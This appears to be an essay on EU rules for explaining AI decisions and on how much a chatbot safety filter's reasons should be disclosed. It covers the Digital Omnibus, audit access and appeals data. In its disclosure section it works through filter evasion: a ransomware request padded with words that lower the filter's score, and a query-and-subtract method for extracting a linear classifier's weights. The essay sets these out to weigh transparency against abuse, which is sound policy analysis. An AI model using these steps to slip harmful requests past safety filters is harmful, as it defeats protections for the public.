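The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list the chapter containing Article 86 among the postponed parts, so Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. It is less clear how anyone can use it before December 2027, because the rules that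 define high-risk systems are also postponed. According to Legal 500, systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, with a separate rule for systems meant for public authorities.

### Regulators and outside auditors

Regulators and auditors need to know how a filter treats everyone, so an explanation of one decision is of limited use to them. They need error rates for different groups, samples of decisions and the chance to run their own tests. Coefficients could help them choose what to test, for instance by showing a positive coefficient on a word for a minority group. But an auditor with coefficients and no data could not tell how many people the fault affects.

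European rules now give some outsiders better access to ChatGPT. From January 2027, OpenAI must arrange an outside audit every year and open data to approved researchers, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that other researchers have a right only to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. This data would reveal little about refusals, which happen in private conversations. It is also uncertain how much of this access extends to ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a system related to search, which would require OpenAI to include it in the service's risk assessment.

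The AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act for the Commission, has stronger powers. Under the text of the Digital Omnibus on EUR-Lex, it alone supervises most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI systems in very large search engines. Its inspectors may enter a company's premises, copy data and ask staff to explain documents. An inspector who can question a filter's engineers and see their test results has less need for a formula that anyone could read. However, the Act gives most blocked chatbot users no right to a reason.

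### How much to disclose

Reasons help people contest mistakes, many of which would otherwise stand. Between November 2024 and August 2025, Appeals Centre Europe, which independently reviews social media decisions, received nearly 10,000 disputes, more than 3,300 of them within its remit. More than three quarters of its rulings went against the platform. This is not the platforms' error rate, since people tend to appeal when they have a good case, and the figure includes rulings made because a platform sent no content.

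Many people won't know they can ask for a reason. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that organizations using high-risk AI should offer explanations without being asked, and that people should be able to file a complaint if they don't get one.

The argument against detailed reasons is that attackers receive them too. With the invented coefficients, knowing that "remove" subtracts 1.2 would help an engineer understand the victim's case, but it helps an attacker just as much. The attacker can send "write ransomware today, remove nothing", which scores −2.5 + 0.4 + 2.3 − 0.1 − 1.2 = −1.1, and the filter lets the request through.

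Revealing only the score would not keep a linear filter's coefficients secret for long. An attacker could submit an empty text to learn the bias, then submit each word by itself and subtract:

coefficient of a word = score of the word alone − score of the empty text

Attackers would need 10,001 queries to recover the full list of weights from a linear filter with 10,000 word features. They could do the same with probabilities, which anyone can convert back into scores. An expressive classifier has no fixed list to recover, but attackers can still use its scores to tell whether each change to a request brings them closer to getting through. If the company reveals only whether the filter blocked the text, the search takes longer but remains possible.

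Advocates of openness reply that secrecy offers weak protection. François and colleagues cite the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which reports a general consensus among security experts that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who often obtain the tools anyway. The comparison is imperfect because defenders can use a published tool to find and fix software flaws, whereas attackers can use a deployed filter's coefficients to evade it until the developer changes it.

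A company doesn't have to give everyone the same amount of detail. Telling a user that a request appeared to break the rule against creating malware reveals little if the rules are public, and it gives a wrongly blocked person something to dispute. The company can reserve scores and coefficients for auditors. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The same procedure could also protect explanations that might help someone build a weapon, though the court was not considering that risk.

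Telling a user which rule a filter applied is sometimes not enough. If a filter blocks a biologist's ten-page laboratory protocol, the biologist may need to know which sentence triggered it, but the same information would help someone trying to disguise a dangerous protocol. A company could restrict such details to verified users, but students and independent researchers who have no institution to vouch for them would then get less help.
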